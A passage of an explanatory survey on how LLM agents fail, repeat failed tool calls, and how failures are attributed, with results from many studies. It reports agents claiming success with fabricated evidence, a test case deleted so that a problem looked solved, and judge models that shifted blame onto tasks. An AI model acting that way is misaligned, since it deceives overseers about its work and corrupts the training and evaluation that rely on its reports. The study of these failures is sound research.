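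A joint test by government AI institutes produced much higher figures. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, searched transcripts of cybersecurity tasks for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found signs of problems with the environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of another's. These figures are probably too high as estimates of how often such problems caused the failure, because an agent can encounter a fault and then fail for a different reason. But in one task, four of ten attempts clearly failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py".

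### A missing program mistaken for a missing permission

An agent can keep believing a false premise even after repeated contradiction. In one run, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared and control who could use it. Its first command failed with "sudo: not found" because the machine had no sudo program, but the agent wrote that it seemed to lack sudo privileges.

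At step 2, the agent ran two commands joined with "&&", which runs the second only if the first succeeds. The first tried to create the folder without sudo, and the second tried to create a user group with sudo. The reply was again "sudo: not found". Only the second command used sudo, so the first must have succeeded, and the folder now existed.

At step 3 the agent instead concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. It tried a temporary location, again joining the command to one that used sudo, got the same reply, and decided that it couldn't create folders there either. It spent steps 5 to 10 building the shared folder inside its home directory and setting up the access rules there. Its final check confirmed the rules but also showed that the folder was in the wrong location.

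The agent tried three locations but never changed its explanation. Listing /srv would have shown that the folder was there. Checking which account it was using would probably have shown that it didn't need sudo.

Zhao and colleagues present this run as a false premise, but it also fits their definition of misread output. The annotators agreed closely on causes, which shows that they applied the categories consistently, but categories applied consistently can still overlap. The exact share for false premises is therefore somewhat uncertain.

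### After lock-in

The annotators also recorded what each agent mainly did after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues count every step after that point as wasted.

| Main activity | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
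| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Giving up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Agents in the first group knew that something was wrong but misdiagnosed the cause. The figure for this group is one of the few that cover an agent's diagnosis as well as its next action. It doesn't separate agents that blamed correct work from those that blamed the environment or the wrong part of their own code.

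The wrong diagnosis may also be why these runs were past recovery. If an agent had found and fixed the true cause at step 15, the annotators would have had no reason to place lock-in at step 12. The figures therefore don't show that the agents were already unable to recover when they began to repair the wrong problem.

Mistakes were common in successful runs too, and 71% of those runs recovered from at least one. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent tries to recover. But a limit of 5 steps would cut off up to half of the successful recoveries, so a long recovery is a better reason to recheck the diagnosis than to stop.

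Agents received a visible error signal in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. In 92% of the successful runs, they responded to at least one signal before lock-in, compared with only 37% of the failed ones. The comparison favours the successful runs because they never locked in, so a response at any point could count. In failed runs, the first signal often came too late for agents to respond before lock-in. Some of the gap probably reflects real differences in how agents used the signals, but the study can't show how much.

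All seven models date from 2025, and stronger ones may make different mistakes or recover more often.

### Failures that seem to support the diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis can last because the agent's own actions produce evidence for it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for faults in cloud systems, describes agents that test a service on the wrong port (the number that identifies a connection point on a machine). The connection fails because of the agent's mistake, but the agent may treat the failure as a symptom of the fault it is looking for.

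Other agents get feedback that supports every diagnosis equally. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent repaired failing software tests by changing what they clicked on, what they checked or the order of their steps. Its repairs never converged in 3 of 10 groups of test scenarios. In the worst group, the system produced 113 reports in a row without creating a test that could run, and it used all 16 permitted retries before each report.

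The agent's only feedback was whether the test passed the next time. A faulty test or an unstable environment can make a test fail again, so the agent learned little from another failure, as with the restyled invoice patch. One scenario kept failing until its test case was deleted, which made the problem appear solved.

### The failed call in the prompt

Agents can also repeat a failed call for a reason that has little to do with their diagnosis. When a call fails, the harness normally adds both the call and the error to the prompt. The error gives the model a reason to try something else, but language models also tend to copy text already in the prompt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which effect was stronger in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

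Gumaan's main measure is corrective gain, which compares the probability that the model will write a particular call before and after seeing it fail:

$$G = \log P(\text{call} \mid \text{history before the call}) - \log P(\text{call} \mid \text{history with the call and its error})$$

The gain is positive if the feedback made the model less likely to repeat the call and negative if it made repetition more likely.

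To separate copying from the meaning of the error, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The rise in log-probability with this reply measures the effect of having the call in the prompt. The further change when the error replaces the neutral reply measures the effect of learning that the call failed. The two changes add up to the negative of the gain:

$$-G = \Delta_{\text{copying}} + \Delta_{\text{meaning}}$$

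For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the gain in a simulated office with twelve tools was −13.91 nats (natural-logarithm units). Copying contributed 11.67 nats and meaning 2.24, so the error message made the repeat slightly more likely instead of less. Gumaan suggests this happens because an error message often repeats the names of the tool and the argument.

The gain was negative for every model Gumaan tested, both in the simulated office and in a separate program-repair test. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In program repair, the error pushed the models away from the failed code, but copying had a much stronger effect.

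Gumaan also compared the failed call's probability with the probabilities of the correct call and two other wrong calls. Among these four, the failed call's average share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The share after the failure ranged from 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.88 for the smallest model.

When the models always chose the most probable next token (the unit of text a model writes at each step), they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases. Almost all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, and two of the other three models never repeated the call exactly. So although the shift in probability was general, it didn't always change what a model wrote.

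Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, for example by leaving out an argument, so repeating any of these failed calls is always wrong. After a transient fault, the same tendency to copy would produce a retry, which is the right action, but not because the model had diagnosed the fault. The measurements also don't show what cause the models inferred.

### Stopping the copying

Gumaan tested changes to the error message in two models. Making the message shorter or more detailed did not clearly change the probability that the model would repeat the failed call, nor did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat slightly more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed most of the effect, and a bare note that the attempt had failed worked about as well.

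Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks, with up to six steps for each. The model always chose the most probable next token.

| Treatment of a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Add "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
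| Delete the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Prevent the model from writing the same call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Replace the call and prevent repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed attempt greatly increased repetition, although it was meant to give the agent a fresh start. The deletion restored the prompt that had produced the failed call, and a model that always takes the most probable token will write the same call again from the same prompt. If the model had chosen its tokens partly at random, as many deployed agents do, the second attempt might have been different.

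Blocking exact repeats stopped the agent from resending the same call, but it didn't help the agent solve more tasks. In one run, the agent tried to save a number to a file with an argument that the tool couldn't read, and sent the same call five times. When Gumaan blocked exact repeats, the agent added pieces of the error message to the call, which made each new call different, but it kept the faulty argument.

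The instruction not to repeat had the opposite result, raising the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14 without a statistically clear change in repetition. Gumaan has no explanation for this, and a difference of four tasks in one very small model is too little to support a general recommendation.

### Does a failed attempt contaminate the next one?

The advice to delete failed attempts rests on the idea of context contamination, in which an earlier failure makes later attempts worse. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, turned this into a mathematical model. The first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$, and every later attempt, made with a failure in the prompt, succeeds with a lower probability $p_1$. The probability of success within K attempts is then

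$$P_K = 1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang fitted this model to a published result in which a coding agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. In the fitted model, each later attempt succeeds only 11.3% of the time. Assuming eight steps per attempt, Yang calculates that an error at each step is 7.1 times as likely after a failed attempt.

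This is weak evidence for contamination. Yang fitted the model's one adjustable number to a single result, so the model would have matched that result perfectly whatever the cause. A simpler explanation is that some tasks are harder than others. The tasks an agent fails on its first attempt are mostly the hard ones, and it would probably fail many of them again from a fresh start.

Yang's other data support that explanation. Two agents that did start afresh each time solved 49.5% and 44.1% of tasks within five attempts. If their attempts had been independent, they would have solved 86.7% and 79.0%. These gaps are larger than the one Yang attributes to contamination. Yang accepts that the gaps come from task difficulty, which Yang's model leaves out, but still describes clearing the prompt as always beneficial. That conclusion depends on a clean start giving the agent an independent chance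 of success, which it didn't for Gumaan's agent.

### Larger models

The copying effect was weaker in larger models within each family Gumaan tested. A line through all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that point ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out, so Gumaan warns against using the line as a forecast. Except for Woo and colleagues' experiments on how error reports reach the model, the studies of larger models measure something slightly different from this effect.

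In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a call and got the same result, whether or not the call had failed. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarised older steps to save space.

In a more controlled test, Chen and colleagues either kept or removed the record of the last completed call at 300 points in these runs. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it, which shows that deleting history can cause repetition in a larger model too. This doesn't contradict Gumaan's result, because many of the calls had presumably succeeded, and an agent that can't see that it has finished a step has good reason to do it again.

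Even when repeated calls were blocked, Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block. Chen and colleagues reduced loops from 57.3% to 6.1% of tasks by training the model on examples of its own loops, each paired with the first different action that followed. But the share of tasks solved rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the same method raised it from 37.7% to 44.8%. Loops seem to be partly a cause of failure and partly a sign that the agent can't find another approach.

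A model's size alone doesn't predict whether it repeats calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that chose one call at a time with agents that planned the whole task and revised the plan only after a failure. On one set of questions, Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call in 45.5% of tasks when it worked step by step and 5.9% when it planned ahead. For GPT-5 mini, the rate fell from 39.5% to 6.3%. GPT-4.1 mini and the much larger Qwen3-235B stayed below 3% with both approaches.

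After a failed search, Gemini-3-Flash often sent exactly the same search again. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write out the rest of the plan focuses the model on the overall goal. An agent that plans ahead also chooses calls less often, which could explain part of the difference.

A model may also repeat an idea without copying the words. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models an incorrect solution to a problem and asked them to check it before writing their own. On a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. Stronger models lost much less. On four such sets, one incorrect solution lowered accuracy by at most about six percentage points for GPT-5 and four for Gemini 3 Pro.

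In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the failed one than solutions they wrote from scratch, even when the models were told in the prompt that the earlier solution was wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar pattern with multiple-choice questions. More than 75% of the wrong answers from seven open-weight models matched a mistake already in the conversation. With four options and one earlier mistake, a wrong answer picked at random would match it a third of the time.

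Reasoning before answering may help, though the evidence is mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, and that larger size didn't reduce the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned first didn't show it. But Cheng and colleagues tested reasoning models, including two from the Qwen3 family, and still found large drops in performance. None of these studies used failed tool calls, so they suggest how a wrong diagnosis might persist in an agent but don't test whether it does.

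### When worse feedback helped

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found that an agent could do better when its feedback was less accurate. The agent had to solve a lockbox, a puzzle with four moving parts where one part's position can block another. It had 20 moves to release the last part and had to work out the hidden connections by trying to move the parts.

In a simulation, GPT-4o received a written description of the parts after each move. Zenkri and Brock sometimes reversed the reported outcome, describing a moved part as unmoved or an unmoved part as moved. They ran 30 trials at each of seven reversal rates. With accurate feedback, the agent succeeded in 23.3% of trials. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that level when 40% of outcomes were reversed, then fell at higher reversal rates.

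The agent also looped less with 40% noise in its feedback. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop when a sequence of at least three moves appeared twice in one trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop with accurate feedback, and the figure was about 26% lower with the noise. They suggest that a blocked part leaves the puzzle looking the same after every attempt, so the agent has nothing new to react to. A false report gives it a reason to try another part.

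The experiment shows only an association between noise, loops and success. A trial ends when the agent solves the puzzle, so successful trials are shorter and a sequence has fewer chances to repeat in them. Fewer loops could therefore be a result of success as well as a cause. Feedback that is wrong 40% of the time also gives the agent little information about any single move, and the agent may have done better simply because its moves became more random. Comparing it with an agent that moves at random would help test this.

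GPT-4o is an old model, and Zenkri and Brock don't attribute the result to better reasoning, so it doesn't justify adding false error messages to a working agent. Requiring a different test after several identical results would be a safer way to introduce variety.

### Repeating an action and repeating a diagnosis

A loop of identical calls is easy to detect, because software can compare each call with earlier ones. Such a check would have missed the sudo agent for much of its run, because the agent moved from one folder to another. The check can also flag an agent that has changed its mind about the cause, such as one that repeats a call exactly because it now thinks a service is restarting and is checking to see whether it is back.

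Seah and colleagues measured repetitive actions and stagnant reasoning separately in two unnamed models. They counted an action as repetitive when the agent made the same call at least three times in a row, and reasoning as stagnant when two consecutive passages shared more than 75% of their words.

| | Repeated actions | Stagnant reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 28.9% of runs | 55.3% of runs |
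| Model F | 12.4% of runs | 3.6% of runs |

At least a quarter of Model E's runs contained stagnant reasoning without a repeated action, so a check for repeated calls alone would have missed them. In one run, the agent wrote in two consecutive turns that the system was "consistently unresponsive to tool calls" and that it was giving up, but the agent remained stuck. Model F more often repeated its actions while changing the wording of its reasoning. Repeated wording is only a rough sign of an unchanged diagnosis, because an agent can restate the same diagnosis in different words.

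Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, tried to detect the lack of progress more directly. Their system makes the agent keep a written list of what it believes about its situation, how confident it is, and what it still has to learn or do. It then calculates a health score over the most recent steps. In simplified form, this is

$$H = 1 - P \times \max(S, R)$$

P is the share of open items that have stayed open throughout those steps, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the same picture of the situation has come back. If the invoice agent's only open question is why the tests fail, and five rewrites don't change its confidence in any cause, then P and S are both 1 and the score falls to 0.

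When the score is too low and the open item is a question, the system requires the agent to look for evidence that would distinguish between the possible answers. The invoice agent would have to run something like a control test instead of attempting a sixth rewrite. Agents using the full system did better than those using any alternative Luo and colleagues tried, on all four benchmarks and with all three models. On a fault diagnosis benchmark, their accuracy was up to 38% higher than with the best alternative. The full system also includes a second check on the agent's written beliefs, so this gain doesn't show how much the loop detection contributed.

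In diagnosis tasks, Luo and colleagues count any large enough change in confidence as progress, whether it rises or falls. An agent that tests the wrong port, sees the connection fail and becomes surer of its mistaken diagnosis would therefore count as making progress, unless the check on its beliefs caught the mistake.

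## Locating the cause in recorded runs

The cause of a failure should be easier to find after a run than during it, because someone reading the full trace can see how everything turned out, while an agent in the middle of the run can see only the steps so far. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether language models can find the cause in 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, the model has to name the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Zhao and colleagues' annotators looked for a similar step in Terminal-Bench runs.

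In one of the benchmark's runs, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the two lists and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place. This was the decisive error, but it became visible only at step 19, when the team answered five films instead of six.

### Naming an agent and a step

Who&When came with three ways to question a model about a failed run. In All-at-Once, the model reads the whole trace. In Step-by-Step, it reads one step at a time and judges after each whether the decisive error has occurred. In Binary Search, it chooses the half of the trace it thinks contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

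Of the 184 runs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of agents that people designed, and 126 from teams that software assembled. The first set has much longer runs, some with as many as 130 steps. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the three methods with random choice and with a method of their own:

| Method | Agent, human-designed teams | Step, human-designed teams | Agent, software-built teams | Step, software-built teams |
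|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All-at-Once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step-by-Step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary Search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

None of the three original methods beat random choice at finding the step that caused the failure in the shorter runs, and they barely beat it in the longer ones. Liao and colleagues' method traces the wrong answer back through the information that fed into it. It also looks for loops, then asks the model which of up to four suspect steps would have saved the run if corrected.

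That method used GPT-4o, and some newer models do about as well when simply asked for the failing step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that, asked this way, Claude Opus 4.8 found the step in 39.3% of the longer runs and GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4% of the shorter ones. The percentages imply that they tested only 28 of the longer runs, so each one changes the score by about 3.6 percentage points.

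Deng and colleagues report the best result of 2026 on the two sets combined, identifying the correct agent 72.3% of the time and the exact step 52.7% of the time. In their system, the model GLM-5.2 draws a graph of which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces how each suspicious step affected the outcome. With the same model, All-at-Once found the exact step only 17.9% of the time. But if an answer within three steps counts as correct, their system scores 71.7% and All-at-Once 68.5%. The difference in exact-step accuracy might not matter to a developer who will read that part of the trace anyway, but it would matter to a program that has to replace one particular action.

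Accuracy is higher on Who&When Pro, a successor built by inserting an error into successful runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that a run was kept only if the inserted error made it fail, so the step where each failure began is known. Deng and colleagues' system found that step in 80.3% of 300 such runs, though an inserted error may also be easier to spot than one the agent made itself. Finding the step is only part of the diagnosis, and the system was much worse at naming the kind of error, at 41.0%.

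A judge may also have more information than its answer contains. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small models as they read a trace. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model itself found it in 14.3% with the best of three prompts. Some of that gap may exist because the classifier, unlike the prompted model, was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark.

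### What the labels leave out

A label that names only an agent and a step can't record an environment fault. In the invoice case, an annotator who has to name an agent's step could pick the first rewrite of the correct patch, or the point where the agent should have checked the database connection. Either might be a fair criticism of the agent, but neither broke the tests. Who&When Pro adds 18 types of error, but they cover only things that agents do: perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination.

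Jarmak argues that an agent is sometimes the wrong thing to blame. If a defect came in through shared data or an outdated permission, blaming the agent that touched it first or last leads to repairing a part that was working correctly.

Traces can also omit evidence needed to find the cause. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failed runs with the inputs included. A judge that could search the full trace found the responsible part of the system 65.9% of the time and the responsible step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it found the step 17% of the time. Letting the judge rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

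Even a full trace may not be enough to locate the cause of a failure. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of a patch that conflicts with the hidden tests the grader adds afterwards. In the agent's transcript this looks like an ordinary failure, and only the grader's records show the conflict.

People don't always agree on the cause either. When Chen and colleagues' experts labelled the runs independently, their agreement on which step caused the failure was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid attributions. Its benchmark keeps the different attributions, and models did well on it when researchers sampled several answers from each model.

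### A failed agent or a defective task

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang built AutoTriage to determine whether a coding agent failed a benchmark task because of its own limitations or because the task was defective, a question Who&When does not cover. Defects include ambiguous instructions, flaky tests and broken environments.

They tried three models as judges, each with three levels of access. A judge could read only text, explore the files without changing anything, or work in a full sandbox where it could run code and tests. The best of these nine configurations was GPT-5.2 Codex with the full sandbox. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.833 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

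$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, a score of 0.833 means the judges agree on about 92% of cases. Human annotators scored 0.929 with each other, or about 96% agreement on the same assumption. Sandbox access didn't help every model equally, so running a control test seems to help only judges that can make use of it. Another abstract of *Verifying the Verifiers* covers 158 cases from two benchmarks and reports that the share of defective tasks differed considerably between them, so a judge that does well on one benchmark might need checking on the next.

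When the weaker judges were wrong, they tended to blame the task for the agent's failures, and defended the agent with plausible arguments instead of finding what went wrong. This is the opposite of the invoice agent's mistake, and it could do more damage if such judgments are used to choose what an agent learns from.

In reinforcement learning, a failed run makes the agent less likely to repeat what it did. If the task was defective, the agent may learn to avoid correct behaviour, so developers have good reason to remove such runs. But suppose that 80 of 100 failures are the agent's own and 20 come from defective tasks, and that the judge catches all 20 defects but also wrongly blames the task for 20 of the agent's own failures. Half of the runs it removes are real mistakes, and the agent doesn't learn from them. The agent also avoids the penalty for a failure when the run is removed. If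 the judge reads the agent's explanations, training could therefore favour agents that are good at blaming the environment. Hu and colleagues point out that this matters for any system that improves itself using its own critic, since the critic may miss the same mistakes as the agent.

### The model, the harness or the pairing

A failure can also come from how two parts fit together. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models in four harnesses, including OpenCode and Codex CLI, on tasks from up to six benchmarks. They recorded whether each run solved its task and, separately, whether it ended normally and produced a result the grader could read. A run can end normally with the wrong answer, or crash after doing enough to earn credit.

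To find problems with particular pairings, they compared each pair's rate of valid completion with what the averages would predict:

$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot}$$

The first term is the rate for model m in harness h. The others are the model's average over all harnesses, the harness's average over all models, and the overall average. Suppose model A completes 90% of its runs in the first harness and 60% in the second, while model B completes 70% and 80%. Both models average 75%, and the second harness averages 70%, so model A should complete about 70% of its runs there, but its actual rate is 10 points lower. Model A does well in the first harness and model B does well in the second, so replacing either the model or the harness could solve the problem.

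In the real data, these deviations changed sign from one benchmark to another, and the ranking of harnesses depended on the model. A model and harness that work badly together on one kind of task may therefore work well together on another. The measure also requires many runs and can't identify the cause of a single failure.

To diagnose a single failure, Jarmak recommends differential testing. A developer reruns the same piece of work, changing only the agent, the harness or the environment, and checks whether it still fails. If the invoice patch passes on a machine with the right database address, the patch didn't cause the failure.

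### Restarting a run from each step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced the judge's opinion with an experiment. They restored a failed run to the state it was in after a given step, let the same agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. This estimates

$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid \text{history up to step } t, \text{ remaining budget})$$

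The loss at step t is V before the step minus V after it. In a failed run, V starts at the agent's normal chance of solving the task and ends at zero, so the losses add up to that starting chance. The decisive step is the one with the largest loss.

The study used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B. The agent solved most tasks either every time or never. It solved only 21 tasks between two and six times in eight tries, and the 47 failed runs came from these. Each run took an average of 331 restarts.

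In one run, the agent searched for a class in the plotting library Matplotlib at step 6 and turned to the wrong one. When restarted from just before that step, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts, compared with none of 32 from just after it. The search command looked harmless, which was typical of decisive steps, since 81% of them only read something. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit. But in 30 runs no single step accounted for half of the loss, so a failed run may not have a single decisive error.

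Four OpenAI models also read the runs and marked the first mistake. They identified the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. At 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall. The two GPT-6 judges also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator with a software background marked a mistake in only one of those 10, but agreed little better with the experiment. Of the 23 steps this person marked in failed runs, 2 were where the largest loss occurred.

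The figure of 7 in 188 is a harsh measure, because the experiment can't locate the step very precisely either. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of the whole procedure, it found the same step only 28% of the time. The missing drops are better evidence, because only 4 of the 95 different steps they tested this way showed a drop of 0.2 or more, though a smaller drop could be lost in the noise with 16 restarts on each side.

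The judges are also looking for something slightly different from what the experiment measures. An agent may make a real mistake early on that it nearly always corrects later. A judge would be right to call this the first mistake, even though the experiment would correctly show that it had almost no effect on the outcome.

Using the measured curves to choose where to restart improved the agent's success rate. In a calculation from the curves, restarting from scratch at the best point raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the point a judge had labeled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on. Another 60 failed runs, from an agent based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results for the labels but smaller gains from restarting.

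Restarting is less useful for identifying environment faults. If a test machine is broken from the beginning, the agent's chance of success is close to zero throughout, just as it is when the task is too hard, and the study left out such tasks. If a service fails halfway through, the chance of success should drop at that point, but the method would attribute the drop to whatever the agent did at that step. Transient faults are even harder to identify, because the researchers dropped any run they couldn't replay exactly, about a quarter of those they tried, and the agents had no network access.

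Other systems test a diagnosis with fewer resources. *DoVer* (2025) intervenes in the run to see whether the outcome changes. *ProbeAgent* (2026) builds new tasks that keep the condition thought to have caused the failure and checks whether the same agent repeats the mistake, which can distinguish a recurring weakness from a difficulty with one task.

### Whether the location helps the repair

Finding the cause helps an agent only if it leads to a better repair. Deng and colleagues added their diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into written advice for an agent, and accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 points. They compared this with the original system, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from finding the right step.

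Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, separated these effects for short programs. The method gives each line a suspicion score based on which tests run it:

$$s = \frac{n_f}{\sqrt{N_f\,(n_f + n_p)}}$$

N_f is the number of failing tests, n_f is the number of failing tests that run the line, and n_p is the number of passing tests that run it. A line that every failing test runs and no passing test runs scores 1. The score rests on the assumption that the fault is somewhere in the code. If seven of the invoice agent's eleven failing tests run the function the agent edited, and no passing test does, that function scores 0.80 even if the patch is correct.

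Jha tested three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. Each had 16 attempts to replace the most suspicious lines of a failed program, 16 to replace an equally long stretch elsewhere, and 16 to write a new program without seeing the failed one. The second set of attempts is a placebo that shows what a small edit achieves when its location carries no information.

About 4% of the targeted edits, those made at the suspicious lines, worked, compared with 1% of the placebo edits and 10% of the fresh attempts. The targeted edits' advantage over the placebo edits wasn't statistically clear in any single model. Their disadvantage against fresh attempts was much clearer, since fresh attempts solved 40 problems that the targeted edits didn't, while the targeted edits solved 3 that fresh attempts didn't. A fourth model, with 24 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

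One reason is that in 48.9% of the targeted edits, the models put back exactly the lines that Jha had removed. The visible tests also rarely located the fault. Of 488 failed programs, 212 passed every visible test, and only 44 had a visible failing test that pointed to a usable location. The comparison therefore used 177 programs for which a larger, normally hidden set of tests could supply a location.

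*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested what should be carried over from a failed attempt to the next one. The study used three tiny models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and covered 290 model-problem pairs for which all eight earlier attempts had failed. Each treatment allowed four new attempts.

| What the model received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 26 |
| Its failing code | 8 |
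| Its failing code and generic notes | 11 |
| Its failing code and facts from the failed test | 26 |

Showing a model its failing code made it do worse than starting again, which fits Gumaan's finding that small models copy what is in the prompt. Adding facts from the test made up the loss but did no better than a fresh start. Generic notes in the same layout mostly didn't make up the loss. The advantage of facts over generic notes reversed in a small separate sample, so the comparison needs repeating.

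Locating the fault may help more in larger tasks. Jha cites work by Luan and colleagues on teams of agents, in which targeted interventions repaired 20.15% of 536 failures, compared with 6.90% for unguided reruns. Jha also cites a study in which predicting the right file to edit raised the share of software bugs solved from 44.7% to about 49%. A short function is easy to rewrite, so knowing the faulty line saves almost no work. In a project with thousands of files, or a run with a hundred good steps before the bad one, starting again discards much more work.

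### Repairs chosen by another model

A repair can also be right for one agent and wrong for another. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took failed runs and listed possible repairs, each replacing one action at one step. They measured a repair's value as the rise in the agent's chance of success when it continued from the new action instead of the original one.

The agent carrying out the repairs was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The researchers chose its repairs by trying each candidate five times, either with the agent itself or with the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent's probability of success was 0.25 lower with repairs chosen using the larger model than with those chosen using the agent itself. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, its reward was 0.07 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. These losses were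 36% and 45% of the gain from careful selection over picking a repair at random.

In one household run, a smaller and a larger model both benefited from going to the fridge, but at different times. The smaller model gained most from going at the start. The larger model already succeeded from the start without help, so the repair made no difference there and helped most at step 20. Trying each candidate repair 20 times with the larger model was no more useful than trying it twice with the agent itself.

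Even a later version of the same agent was a poor substitute. After one round of training on successful repairs, its choices for its earlier version lost 0.55 to 0.60 in ALFWorld. On a customer-service benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model's choices for a 2-billion-parameter agent lost just 0.03, but choosing well gained only 0.10 there.

These are small models in simple worlds, and a stronger agent might recover from a poorly chosen repair. The result still shows that the definition of a decisive error is incomplete, because whether correcting a step would have saved the run depends on which agent continues from there. Qwen3.8-flash, acting as a judge, chose badly even though it was told which agent that would be. On a separate set of household failures that a single repair could fix, its choices from the written log lost 0.53. The log didn't show what was inside closed cupboards, and supplying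 that information reduced the loss to 0.19. Choosing by running each candidate repair three times with the agent itself lost only 0.07.

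## When repair does damage

Most of the failed repairs described so far only wasted effort. If the invoice agent rewrites its correct patch five times in a private copy of the code, it uses up computing time, but the developer can throw the copy away. A repair does damage when it causes harm that remains after the run, such as a second charge on a customer's card or a deleted database.

Whether a wrong diagnosis does damage depends on what the repair changes. An agent that thinks a request failed may send it again and repeat an operation that had already taken effect. If it thinks a permission is broken, it may get around the problem by changing a setting that other people or programs depend on. An agent that blames its own work may overwrite a version that was correct. An agent that gives up on a faulty system may start over and delete data that had nothing to do with the fault.

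### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $200 and the request times out. The service may have charged the card but its reply was lost, though other causes could produce the same timeout.

| What happened to the first request | What the list of charges shows | Resend without a key | Resend with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | Nothing | One charge | One charge |
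| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | One charge | Two charges | One charge |
| It is still in progress | Nothing yet | Two charges | One charge |

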